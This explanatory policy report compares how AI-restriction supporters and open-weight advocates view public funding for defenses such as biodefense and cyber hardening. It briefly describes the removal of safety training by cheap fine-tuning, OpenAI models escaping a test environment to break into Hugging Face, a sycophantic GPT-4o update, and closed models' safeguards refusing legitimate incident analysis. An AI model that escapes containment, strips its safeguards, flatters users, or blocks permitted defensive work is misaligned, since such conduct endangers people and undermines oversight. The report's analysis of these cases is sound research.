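# Public funding of defensive technologies: do supporters of AI restrictions and supporters of open models agree on it?

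## What counts as defensive technology, and who are the two camps?

Defensive technologies are tools and systems that mainly help people prevent, detect, withstand or recover from attacks and accidents. Examples include fire sprinklers, vaccines, software patches and offline backups. Interest in funding more of them has grown along with artificial intelligence (AI), because a model that helps a chemist or a programmer can also help someone who wants to grow a pathogen or break into a bank.

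Governments can respond to such misuse by restricting AI models, which means legally limiting who may build, release or obtain the most capable ones. They can also spend public money on defenses meant to make attacks fail. The sharpest dispute over restrictions concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Advocates of restrictions want some legal limit on capable models, though many do not want to ban open-weight ones. Open-source advocates oppose limits on releasing weights. People on both sides often say that governments should pay for defenses, but some may want this in addition to restrictions and others in place of them.

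### Open weights and why nobody can recall them

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts billions of them to improve the model's answers, and the finished weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in questions, which makes the model closed, or it can post them for download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that people often call the second kind "open source" even when the developer withholds the training data or code, so that outsiders can change the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. This looser name is also used for the people who defend such releases.

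A developer can fix a closed model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have made anyone install it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main online library of open models, can take a file down, but a determined person needs only one surviving copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, still counts such removals as a real barrier to casual misuse.

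Safeguards on downloaded models can also be removed. Some are filters, separate programs that screen questions and answers, and whoever runs the model can leave them out. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights, and fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can undo them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes an early case in which one team removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model, made by Meta, for under $200 of computing. Researchers have since tried to build refusals that resist tampering, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites experiments that reversed these too, with fewer than 100 examples. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken refusals.

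Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable, since it is hard to get a model to use knowledge it never had. Casper and colleagues report good results for biology and one failure, when researchers tried it on gpt-oss. They describe its use against hacking as an open question, since attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that safeguards can be removed from closed models too. Researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers. A ban on downloads therefore would not end the problem. But OpenAI can monitor that service or shut it down, and nobody can do either with a model file on a stranger's computer.

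### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

Chinese companies make most of the capable open-weight models, and in 2026 those models came within months of the best closed ones. In July the startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price. British and American government testers, however, rated its hacking skills well below those of other leading models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). By September an American developer had reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also called Z.ai, could build complete cyberattack tools unaided. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes this finding in a joint report with the House's select committee on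 the Chinese Communist Party, and puts the cost of stripping such a model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars. By then, officials in Washington were openly discussing restrictions. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described renewed interest in the Commerce Department's Entity List. Adding a company to the list would effectively cut off American access to its models without a license. No new listing had followed by mid-October, as Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. A month later officials were considering a milder measure, requiring American companies to disclose which Chinese models they use, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

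### The two camps, and the people outside them

Advocates of AI restrictions all want some legal limit but disagree about almost everything else. The strictest want to pause the training of more capable models until someone can show that such models are safe. Under a pause, the dispute over whether to release model weights would hardly arise, because the dangerous models would not exist.

Supporters of nonproliferation accept that a few actors will have powerful AI models and try to keep the number small by controlling advanced chips, weights and access. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Capabilities may spread even when weights stay secret. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence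 Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of distillation, which here means training their own models on answers taken from closed American ones. People disagree about how much distillation contributed to Chinese models, and Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes an OpenAI strategist who doubted that it could account for Kimi K3.

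Licensing would require developers to get permission first. Axios describes Anthropic and OpenAI as longtime proponents of safety regimes that in some cases include licensing. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accuses the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. A commercial motive is a good reason to check who gains from a particular rule, but it doesn't make a safety argument wrong. Mandatory testing is milder than licensing. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing both Chinese and American models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and making access to the American market depend on the results. An open-weight model that passed could stay on the market.

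There are also several arguments for openness, and the commercial one is the most prominent. Open-weight models are cheap, and a company can run them on its own machines without sending its data elsewhere. Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance was making the cost argument to lawmakers in December. By then, 77 companies and organizations had signed a July letter against broad or premature restrictions, according to ComplexDiscovery. Academics favor openness because they can inspect and alter a model whose weights they hold, or adapt it to a language that no large company serves.

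Security teams can need open models too. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the intrusion with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the evidence was full of real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own hardware to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Uren quotes a Hugging Face statement that this let it do in hours what would usually take days. This is a single case, but it is evidence against the view that only attackers need models without guardrails.

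Civil-liberties groups argue from principle. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) treats software as speech and objects to export controls on AI models generally, while the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) values open models for their benefits to democracy. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether the law treats weights as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

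Many people fit neither camp. Özcan and colleagues want release in tiers, with more openness for models whose developers have demonstrated their safety. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, opposes a ban and wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who deliver open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. The House committees regard Chinese open-weight models as a threat, but the first heading in their recommendations is about building an American alternative. OpenAI prefers to keep its best models closed but publishes the weights of others. Under a White House framework, companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly exempts released open models. Conner (2026), in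 *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the same framework de facto licensing.

### Why the defensive label is hard to apply

The blog post *Beyond Defensive Technology* defines defensive technologies as those that preserve the status quo by securing it against change, warning of change, or restoring it afterwards. This definition usefully covers accidents as well as attacks. It also exposes a problem, because some people live under a status quo that should not be preserved. Research that makes an AI model resistant to manipulation protects a hospital's chatbot, but it would equally protect a dictator's censorship software from dissidents trying to trick it.

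A more common difficulty is that the same tool can help both defenders and attackers. A program that finds vulnerabilities, meaning flaws through which an intruder can enter, produces the same list whether its user plans to repair them or exploit them. The safeguards that turned Hugging Face away had run into this problem. It also arises in biology. Some vaccine platforms, which are reusable methods for making vaccines against many diseases, use a harmless virus to carry genetic material into the body's cells. Their developers therefore study how to get a virus into cells efficiently and past existing immunity, which someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous would also like to know. Judging a technology's "main effect" thus means judging who is likely to use it, and the answer can change over time.

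The offense-defense balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more, at equal effort. Suppose a hospital's software has 100 flaws and a new AI tool can find 90 of them in a day. If the hospital runs the tool first and repairs those flaws, an attacker with the same tool finds nothing. If the repairs take three months, because engineers must check each one against medical equipment, an attacker who starts on the same day has 90 ways in. The outcome depends on how quickly the hospital makes repairs, so a government that paid only for finding flaws could leave it worse off. Defenders may start from a weaker position in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may add to it.

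Four kinds of defense recur in the policy debate. Biodefense means preventing, detecting and stopping outbreaks, through measures ranging from screening synthetic DNA orders to stockpiling vaccines. Cyber hardening means fixing software flaws before attackers use them and rewriting old programs to eliminate whole classes of flaws. Provenance tools give a photo or video a verifiable record of its origin and edits, while watermarks are signals in AI output that let software recognize it later. Societal resilience, the broadest kind, is the ability of institutions to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm, whatever its source.

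### Why markets underpay for defense

Much of this protection is a public good, because it covers people who did not pay for it and protecting one more person takes nothing from the rest. For example, a network that monitors sewage for new diseases might cost $10 million a year and spare each of 50 cities $1 million in losses. The network would be worth five times its price, but no city would buy it alone, since it would spend $10 million to save $1 million. Each mayor would also have a reason to wait for the others to pay, because an early warning would reach every city whether or not it had contributed.

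Some defenses mostly protect whoever pays for them. A bank that adds a second login step, for example, has good reason to fund that on its own. The case for public money is strongest where the benefit spreads widely, as with disease monitoring or the free software components that thousands of companies use but none owns. AI developers add to the shortfall because they bear only part of the cost when someone misuses their models.

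Governments can fill the gap by buying defenses directly, promising to buy them once someone has developed them, or offering tax credits. They can also use liability law and insurance to put the cost of harm on whoever caused it. This requires someone to hold responsible, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it unclear who that should be after a third party has modified an open-weight model.

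## Do open-source advocates want defensive spending instead of restrictions?

Some open-source advocates do want defensive spending instead of restrictions. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case, arguing that governments should build resilience and reject nonproliferation. The companies that defended open weights in 2026 mostly made narrower requests for public money for computing, datasets and security tools, and for no early limits on releases. A few groups would pair such money with light rules for the most capable models.

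### The case for resilience over restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They developed it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify limits on what companies may release.

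Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defenses against misuse have to sit downstream of the model, where attackers strike, because a model usually lacks the context to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones. A criminal might ask for a persuasive email to an employee of a large company, and so might a marketing department. The criminal's email is phishing because of the rest of the plan, such as the stolen personal details and the fake login page, which the model has no access to. A model strict enough to refuse the criminal would also refuse the marketing department. Mail filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff training can still stop the attack, and they also work when a human wrote the email.

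Some open-source advocates argue that restrictions depend on a single chokepoint. Nuclear nonproliferation has one that is hard to get around, because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Even so, enforcing it has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They say AI has no such material. Researchers around the world know how to build capable models, and foreign states can match the leading ones within months. If someone steals a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, a country that relied on keeping models scarce has no other protection in place.

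Suppose, as a made-up example, that a restriction keeps a dangerous model from 90% of would-be attackers, while three separate defenses each stop 60% of attacks and fail independently. Together, the three defenses let through 6.4% of attacks (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 10% for the restriction. If one defense fails, the other two let through 16%. If the restriction fails with no defenses behind it, every attack gets through. But a government with both the restriction and the defenses would let through only 0.64%. The chokepoint argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on restrictions alone. To reject restrictions altogether, Narayanan and Kapoor also have to show that they weaken the other defenses.

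They give several reasons to think so. With fewer companies making models, a flaw in one model would affect more of the products built on it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers inside those companies would have the deep access that safety work needs. Defenders would lose useful tools, while determined attackers could train their own models. A government could reduce that loss by giving vetted defenders access to restricted models, though a small-town hospital is unlikely to be among the first to get it.

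Restrictions would also have to grow stricter over time. As hardware and training methods improve, more people can afford to train a model of any given ability. A government that wanted to keep that ability scarce would have to add developer licenses to chip controls, then limit open weights and even paid access to closed models. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restrictions to say at which step they would stop.

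Their historical examples only partly support this prediction. The American government once put export controls on encryption software, proposed requiring a back door for government access, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and the executive branch later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. This shows that a government can badly misjudge a useful technology, but the controls shrank instead of growing. Dynamite supports the prediction better, because terrorist bombings after its invention helped expand federal surveillance.

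Another objection is that limits on releases are unfair because they fall on companies and their customers, most of whom have done no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count forecasts of AI catastrophe among those beliefs. Paying for defenses does not restrict anyone's freedom in the same way, but it does take money from taxpayers, who are as blameless as developers. Narayanan and Kapoor also credit regulation with ending races to cut corners on safety in mining, meatpacking and steamboats, because it made companies bear the cost of their own carelessness. They do not apply this reasoning to misuse, where a criminal uses a developer's model to harm someone. Anyone who thinks developers should pay for misuse they could foresee will find the fairness objection the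 least convincing part of the case against restrictions.

Resilience, by contrast, works wherever the threat comes from. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop a terrorist whether the instructions came from an American model, a Chinese one or a library. Making a biological weapon also takes materials, equipment and hands-on skill, so there are several places to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor support funding for such screening, for tracking dangerous materials, and for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids. They would also extend bug bounties, rewards for reporting software flaws, beyond the products of technology companies. They expect these measures to be far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation, but they give no figures for either.

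### The history of bug-finding tools

Their main supporting example is programs that find software flaws automatically. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until one makes it crash, which often indicates a flaw an intruder could use. A symbolic execution engine works out mathematically which inputs would send a program down each path in its code. Anyone has been able to download such tools for years, and they have found flaws on a scale no human could match.

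According to Narayanan and Kapoor, automated bug-finding tools became core equipment for defenders, who also paid for most of their development. Defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. A company can run a fuzzer on its own source code before selling a product, while an outsider may have only the finished version. Google has since added language models to the fuzzing tools it uses on open-source software. Narayanan and Kapoor question why language models should call for extraordinary measures when society has already absorbed superhuman bug-finding without banning it.

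The case is good evidence that a freely available tool useful for both attack and defense need not favor attackers. It is weaker evidence about the newest AI models. A fuzzer finds crashes, but turning a crash into a working break-in has usually taken skill. The shortage of skilled attackers protected many systems that nobody had bothered to secure. The Zhipu model that the House committees described in September could build complete attack tools unaided, which removes much of that protection. Defenders also gain less from their access to the code when software is open source, because attackers can read it too. Biology has no equivalent of fixing a product before its release, since nobody can quickly fix weaknesses in the human immune system.

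Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier changes in computer security "completely upset" the balance between attackers and defenders for a brief period, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think government action to improve security might plausibly have reduced the damage. That supports spending early, but it doesn't show whether a temporary limit on the attackers' tools would also have helped, because no government tried one.

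### What Narayanan and Kapoor concede

They do not oppose every restriction. They accept that limiting access to advanced models "might be helpful in the short run," but add that open-weight models are only months behind. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that put the gap in hacking skills at four to seven months. They also consider voluntary testing before release a mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare for a new capability if companies and governments did it well. They call American export controls on chips modest, too, and think reasonable people can disagree about them.

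In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call it counterproductive to restrict the spread of automated bug-finding "unless this offense-defense balance changes." They also sort resilience policies by how much each depends on their forecast. Early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and defenses against known risks would help however AI develops, and Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people who fear superintelligence will support these policies. Open model releases help only if AI remains controllable in the way earlier technologies were, and could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They recommend such releases "cautiously" and want governments to be ready to change course.

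These concessions imply that restrictions and defenses complement each other for a few months and are alternatives after that. Delaying a release is useful if someone uses the time to repair hospital software. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenses, not restrictions, as a lasting policy. They also warn that a government that neglects resilience will be forced to impose harsher and less effective restrictions. By their reasoning, open-source advocates have a selfish reason to want defensive spending, because it makes limits on open models less likely.

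### What the industry asks governments to fund

On July 24, 2026, a group of technology companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft hosts on its website. It began with 35 signers, and more than 270 companies and organizations had joined by August 3, including Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face. The signers acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks," but they oppose prohibition and want policymakers to expand access to computing for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and avoid premature restrictions.

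Little of this is defensive spending. Evaluation frameworks, which are standard ways to test what a model can do and how it fails, can help defenders. Cheaper computing for startups helps only if those startups work on defensive technology. The signers describe the datasets and tools as "training assets" and justify the requests mostly on the grounds of competition and American leadership.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27 with 36 partners, and the list later passed 100. In NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the founders ask companies and governments to invest in datasets, evaluation frameworks, attack simulators and red-teaming tools. Attack simulators let security teams rehearse an intrusion safely, and red-teaming tools help friendly testers find a system's weak points by attacking it. Members are also contributing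 software. Nvidia released a framework that makes AI agents easier to test and audit, and Hugging Face had already offered a file format that prevents a downloaded model from running hidden code on the user's machine. These are all defensive technologies, but the founders do not say how much governments should pay or how to divide the cost with companies.

Neither group asks for biodefense money, and neither the letter nor the Alliance's statement mentions vaccines, disease monitoring or DNA screening. This isn't evidence of opposition, since software companies writing about software had no particular reason to bring up vaccines. But attackers may already have the advantage in biology, where access to the same model helps defenders least. If an open-weight model helped someone make a pathogen, the attack simulators and datasets on the Alliance's list would be of little use. Narayanan and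 Kapoor's proposals do cover that case.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, has gone further toward accepting rules. Its request for defensive funding came in August, before the December appeal that Dille reported. In BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), chief executive Victoria Espinel asked governments to invest in evaluation frameworks, red-teaming tools and reference datasets. She also wanted the law to hold organizations responsible for how they use a model, not for whether its weights are open.

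A month before that, BSA (2026) had told the Senate Commerce Committee that safeguards might be appropriate for the most advanced models, but only those that exceed a high computing threshold and that an evaluation shows to pose material national security risks, such as expert-level help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks. It also backed proposals to make two public bodies permanent by law: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing center, and the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing and data. BSA thus supported public spending alongside light testing. It did not say what should happen to an open-weight model that crosses the threshold, the case the two camps disagree about most.

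Others have taken similar positions. Two days before the open letter appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly and get powerful tools to cyber defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). OpenAI signed the letter within days. Hedlin would tie public money for American open-weight developers to safety standards. In *Openness Made All of This Possible*, the Open Source Initiative opposes the restrictions under discussion in Washington but grants that a "more mindful approach" to releasing models is sensible.

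### Openness itself as the defense

Many signers argue instead that open models already are the defense. In its founding statement for the Alliance, Nvidia calls them "defensive assets, not liabilities." On this view, governments help most by not restricting releases, and public money is welcome but secondary.

Part of the argument is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, on machines they control, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its July break-in. Defenders do need this, but an open release also gives attackers the same model, so whether society gains depends on who makes better use of it. An organization with a security team can put a new model to work within days, while a school district without such a team gains little because it will never run the model, even though it could download it.

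The main analogy is to open-source software. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) cites estimates that between 76 and 99 percent of commercial software codebases contain open-source components, and credits their success to anyone being able to inspect them and fix flaws. A programmer can find a faulty line of code, correct it and send out an update, but researchers can only partly interpret model weights, and nobody can push a repair to copies already downloaded. Outsiders still learn a great deal by experimenting on open models, and some of what they learn improves closed ones. But allowing people to look for flaws doesn't fund that work. The Linux Foundation concedes that "openness alone does not guarantee trust" and that AI still needs testing, safeguards and human oversight, all of which cost money.

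The signers also warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure. This is plausible, but the number of independent models matters more than whether they are open. If thousands of companies built on the same popular open-weight model, they would share its flaws too.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, explains why Mozilla signed the letter and disputes the case for control in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026). He points out that a closed developer can cut off only its own customers, and argues that the attackers people fear "were never customers." He also argues that foreign developers will keep releasing strong models anyway, a problem that is hard to address with American law alone. His claim about customers is too strong, because a criminal can open an account like anyone else, and a company that monitors its service may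 catch him.

### Commercial motives

Many of these organizations would profit from the policies they recommend. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that a company's business model helps predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that nobody else has, and both were preparing to go public. Anthropic did not sign the letter, but Google and OpenAI did, even though most of their models are closed.

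Krikorian argues that closed developers have a great deal of money to protect, since by Mozilla's figures open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn about 4% of the revenue. Krikorian also says that the loudest safety arguments were made around the time models became cheap, but that this doesn't prove a conspiracy. The timing is doubtful even as a hint, because by Krikorian's own account Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned Congress about open-source AI three years earlier.

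Some supporters of openness do not sell chips. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher and former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Narayanan and Kapoor both work at Princeton University, though Kapoor is also a senior fellow at Mozilla.

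These interests help explain what the companies asked for. Cloud providers and chipmakers signed a letter asking for more public computing, and security companies joined an alliance asking for more security tools. Most of these companies would have nothing to sell to a sewage monitoring network.

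## Do advocates of restrictions support defensive spending?

Advocates of restrictions rarely argue against defensive spending, but few lobby for it. The main exception is Anthropic, which has given governments a long list of biological and cyber defenses to fund alongside mandatory testing of AI models. The Center for AI Safety discusses such defenses briefly in a long strategy paper, and its lobbying arm does not list them among its published priorities. The Future of Life Institute did not ask for them when it advised the White House in 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, doubts that they could do enough.

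### Anthropic's requests

*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, described three ways to prevent biological attacks that use AI. Companies can build guardrails into their models, governments can pass transparency rules and later more targeted laws, and society can develop defenses such as outbreak monitoring, air purification, faster vaccines and better protective equipment. Amodei put the defenses last and wrote that "our expectations on the defensive side should be limited." He offered Anthropic's help to drug and biotechnology companies but did not say who should pay for the defenses.

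By June, Amodei wanted binding regulation, modeled on the agency that certifies airplanes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and for a government power to block or reverse a release. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control (an AI system acting on its own in ways its developers cannot stop) and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. He mentioned defense only in passing, writing that faster drug approvals might help biodefense and that democracies should jointly make sure they have enough AI-led cyber defenses.

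Anthropic asked for much more in a separate document that month, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). The first of its two parts contains the testing rules, which would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic leaves the method of enforcement open, with options ranging from fines to a ban on further releases until the developer corrects the problem.

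In the second part, Anthropic asks for public investment in resilience. The biological measures include monitoring that can detect unfamiliar pathogens, stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers, cleaner air in hospitals and schools, and drugs that work against many viruses. For cyber defense, Anthropic wants governments to fund the upkeep of open-source software and send engineers to water utilities and school districts that cannot afford their own. It also wants the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported software flaws as it does now, each in under a week. Anthropic gives no dollar amounts and describes the list as "priorities and directions rather than finished policy designs."

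Defenses would help where the testing rules leave gaps. The rules cover a handful of large developers, and Anthropic expects hacking abilities to spread well beyond those companies. One possible penalty is an order to restrict access to a model already in use, which would not affect copies that people had downloaded. Anthropic also considers many of the defenses worth building however AI develops, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, but it wants them in addition to restrictions.

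Anthropic later left defensive spending out of its contribution to the summer's dispute over open models. On July 27, three days after the open letter that Microsoft hosts, it published "Our position on open-weights models." In it, Amodei denied ever having sought to ban open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good." He recommended keeping advanced chips from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Leaving out defensive spending suggests that Anthropic ranks it below these measures when it has to be brief. It doesn't mean that the company had changed its mind, because Amodei was answering an accusation about bans.

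*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that a day later Amodei and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This is also a request for government support, but for tools to slow AI down.

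### The Center for AI Safety and its lobbying arm

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote its main policy paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They reject a moratorium as unenforceable and prefer legal liability to licensing. To deter any country from seeking dominance through AI, they would threaten to sabotage its projects, and they would also keep dangerous models away from terrorists. They want mandatory testing and an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

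Hendrycks and his coauthors express support for defense at the end of their chapter on nonproliferation. They concede that keeping AI from terrorists is no permanent solution, but write that it "gives time for policymakers to increase societal resilience." Governments could use the time to strengthen critical infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, so the chapter treats restrictions and defenses as complements. They add that politicians may be more willing to pay for defenses once AI is prominent in public debate and has made the economy grow. That may be realistic, but a government that waited until then to start measures that take years could waste the time gained from restrictions.

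The authors do support public subsidies for domestic chip factories, because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cut off the West's chip supply. So does the center's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* include federal money for chipmaking, tighter export controls, whistleblower protection and safeguards against AI cyberattacks on infrastructure, but no money to repair the infrastructure's software and nothing for vaccines or disease monitoring.

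The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has also urged policymakers to put the strategy into practice. Its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* summarizes the strategy's deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness measures but omits the passage on resilience. The Action Fund's *Joining the ASAP Coalition* mentions biosecurity, but only as an example of a challenge that faster science might help with.

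### Advocates of a moratorium or a halt

The Future of Life Institute is best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) asks the White House for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, off-switches in all advanced systems, and export controls on the most dangerous models, with no exception for open-source releases. It justifies the export controls by the danger of biological weapons and of attacks on power grids and financial systems, but requests no public money to protect people from either danger. For the grid's security, it proposes that AI companies meet security standards in return for privileged access to electricity.

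The institute has given defense some attention. It financially supported a workshop and a report on AI and biological risk by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026), though private support for a report is very different from lobbying for a biodefense budget. Its earlier recommendations to the Senate included one chapter on deepfakes and another on provenance and watermarking (Future of Life Institute, 2024).

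The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, holds the strictest position. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that countries stop dangerous advances in AI and keep the safe applications they already have. An earlier MIRI research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), explains why MIRI's staff do not expect defenses to be enough. Barnett and Scher compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They favor building an "off switch," the technical and legal means to stop AI development worldwide, and eventually using it.

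Barnett and Scher consider whether heavy investment in defensive technology, which they call defensive acceleration, might offset the misuse that would follow if companies in a lightly regulated world openly released very capable models. They are "pessimistic about such an approach" because some technologies, notably biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against. They are assessing defense as a substitute for restrictions, which leaves open whether it would be worth funding during a halt, and they list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of halting.

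In April 2026, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeated that defensive acceleration is "likely not robust enough." MIRI now described it as developing advanced military weapons to use against adversaries, which would exclude respirators and software repairs. The *Summary* also said that a long moratorium would give people time to adapt to advanced AI, and that narrow AI systems could continue to help with biological and medical problems. MIRI's preferred policy therefore leaves room for defensive work, but MIRI hasn't asked anyone to fund such work under that policy.

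### The attacker's advantage in biology

Anthropic, Hendrycks and MIRI all rely on the argument that biology favors attackers. A pathogen copies itself, so an attacker has nothing more to do after releasing it. Defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify the cause, develop a treatment, manufacture it and get it to millions of people. A hypothetical outbreak that starts with 10 infected people and doubles every five days would reach 640 people after 30 days and about 41,000 after 60. The pathogen can also evolve to evade the treatment, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many natural viruses still have no cure.

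The same arithmetic makes some defenses very valuable. If a monitoring network detected the outbreak on day 30 instead of day 60, responders would face a sixty-fourth as many cases. Respirators and air-cleaning equipment can help before anyone has identified the pathogen, if governments have bought them in advance. The attacker's advantage is greatest against vaccines and drugs that scientists have to design after the attack. Many items on Anthropic's list don't have to be designed after an attack, which may explain why the company wants to fund biodefense despite its doubts.

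Hendrycks and his coauthors compare the problem to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American program of the 1980s to shoot down nuclear missiles. Despite heavy investment, engineers could not build an impermeable shield. But a missile shield had to be nearly perfect because one warhead can destroy a city, whereas a partial defense can end an outbreak. If each infected person would normally infect two others, measures that prevent 60% of those infections reduce the figure to 0.8, and the outbreak shrinks. This argument is weaker for an engineered pathogen that spreads faster or is released in many cities at once.

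Technology could also change the balance between attackers and defenders, as Amodei concedes. In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* added AI to a list of technology priorities and described it as a way to strengthen the other fifteen. This shows that biodefense specialists see uses for AI, but not that defenders will gain more from it than attackers. Until someone shows that, the argument that attackers have the advantage is a good reason not to release a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. But it doesn't justify withholding money from defense, because each respirator is no less useful when defenders are behind.

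Advocates of restrictions disagree about whether the argument extends to hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues think it does for power grids and water systems, whose operators may leave known flaws unrepaired for years or even decades. Some operators cannot shut down for an update, and others use software whose maker has gone out of business. An intruder needs only one such flaw. Amodei is more hopeful and thinks cyber defense might keep up with AI attacks "if we invest in it properly." Funding can address much of Hendrycks's concern, because utilities with enough money can replace old equipment or disconnect it from the internet. Anthropic proposes a publicly funded program to replace such equipment.

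### How long defenses take

In its July statement, Anthropic argued that models should be tested before release because defense is slow. Amodei feared that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, whereas defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American program that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines, as evidence. In June the company had also argued, for the same reason, that governments should start building defenses now, since stockpiles, monitoring systems and hardened infrastructure "take years to build and cannot be stood up in a crisis."

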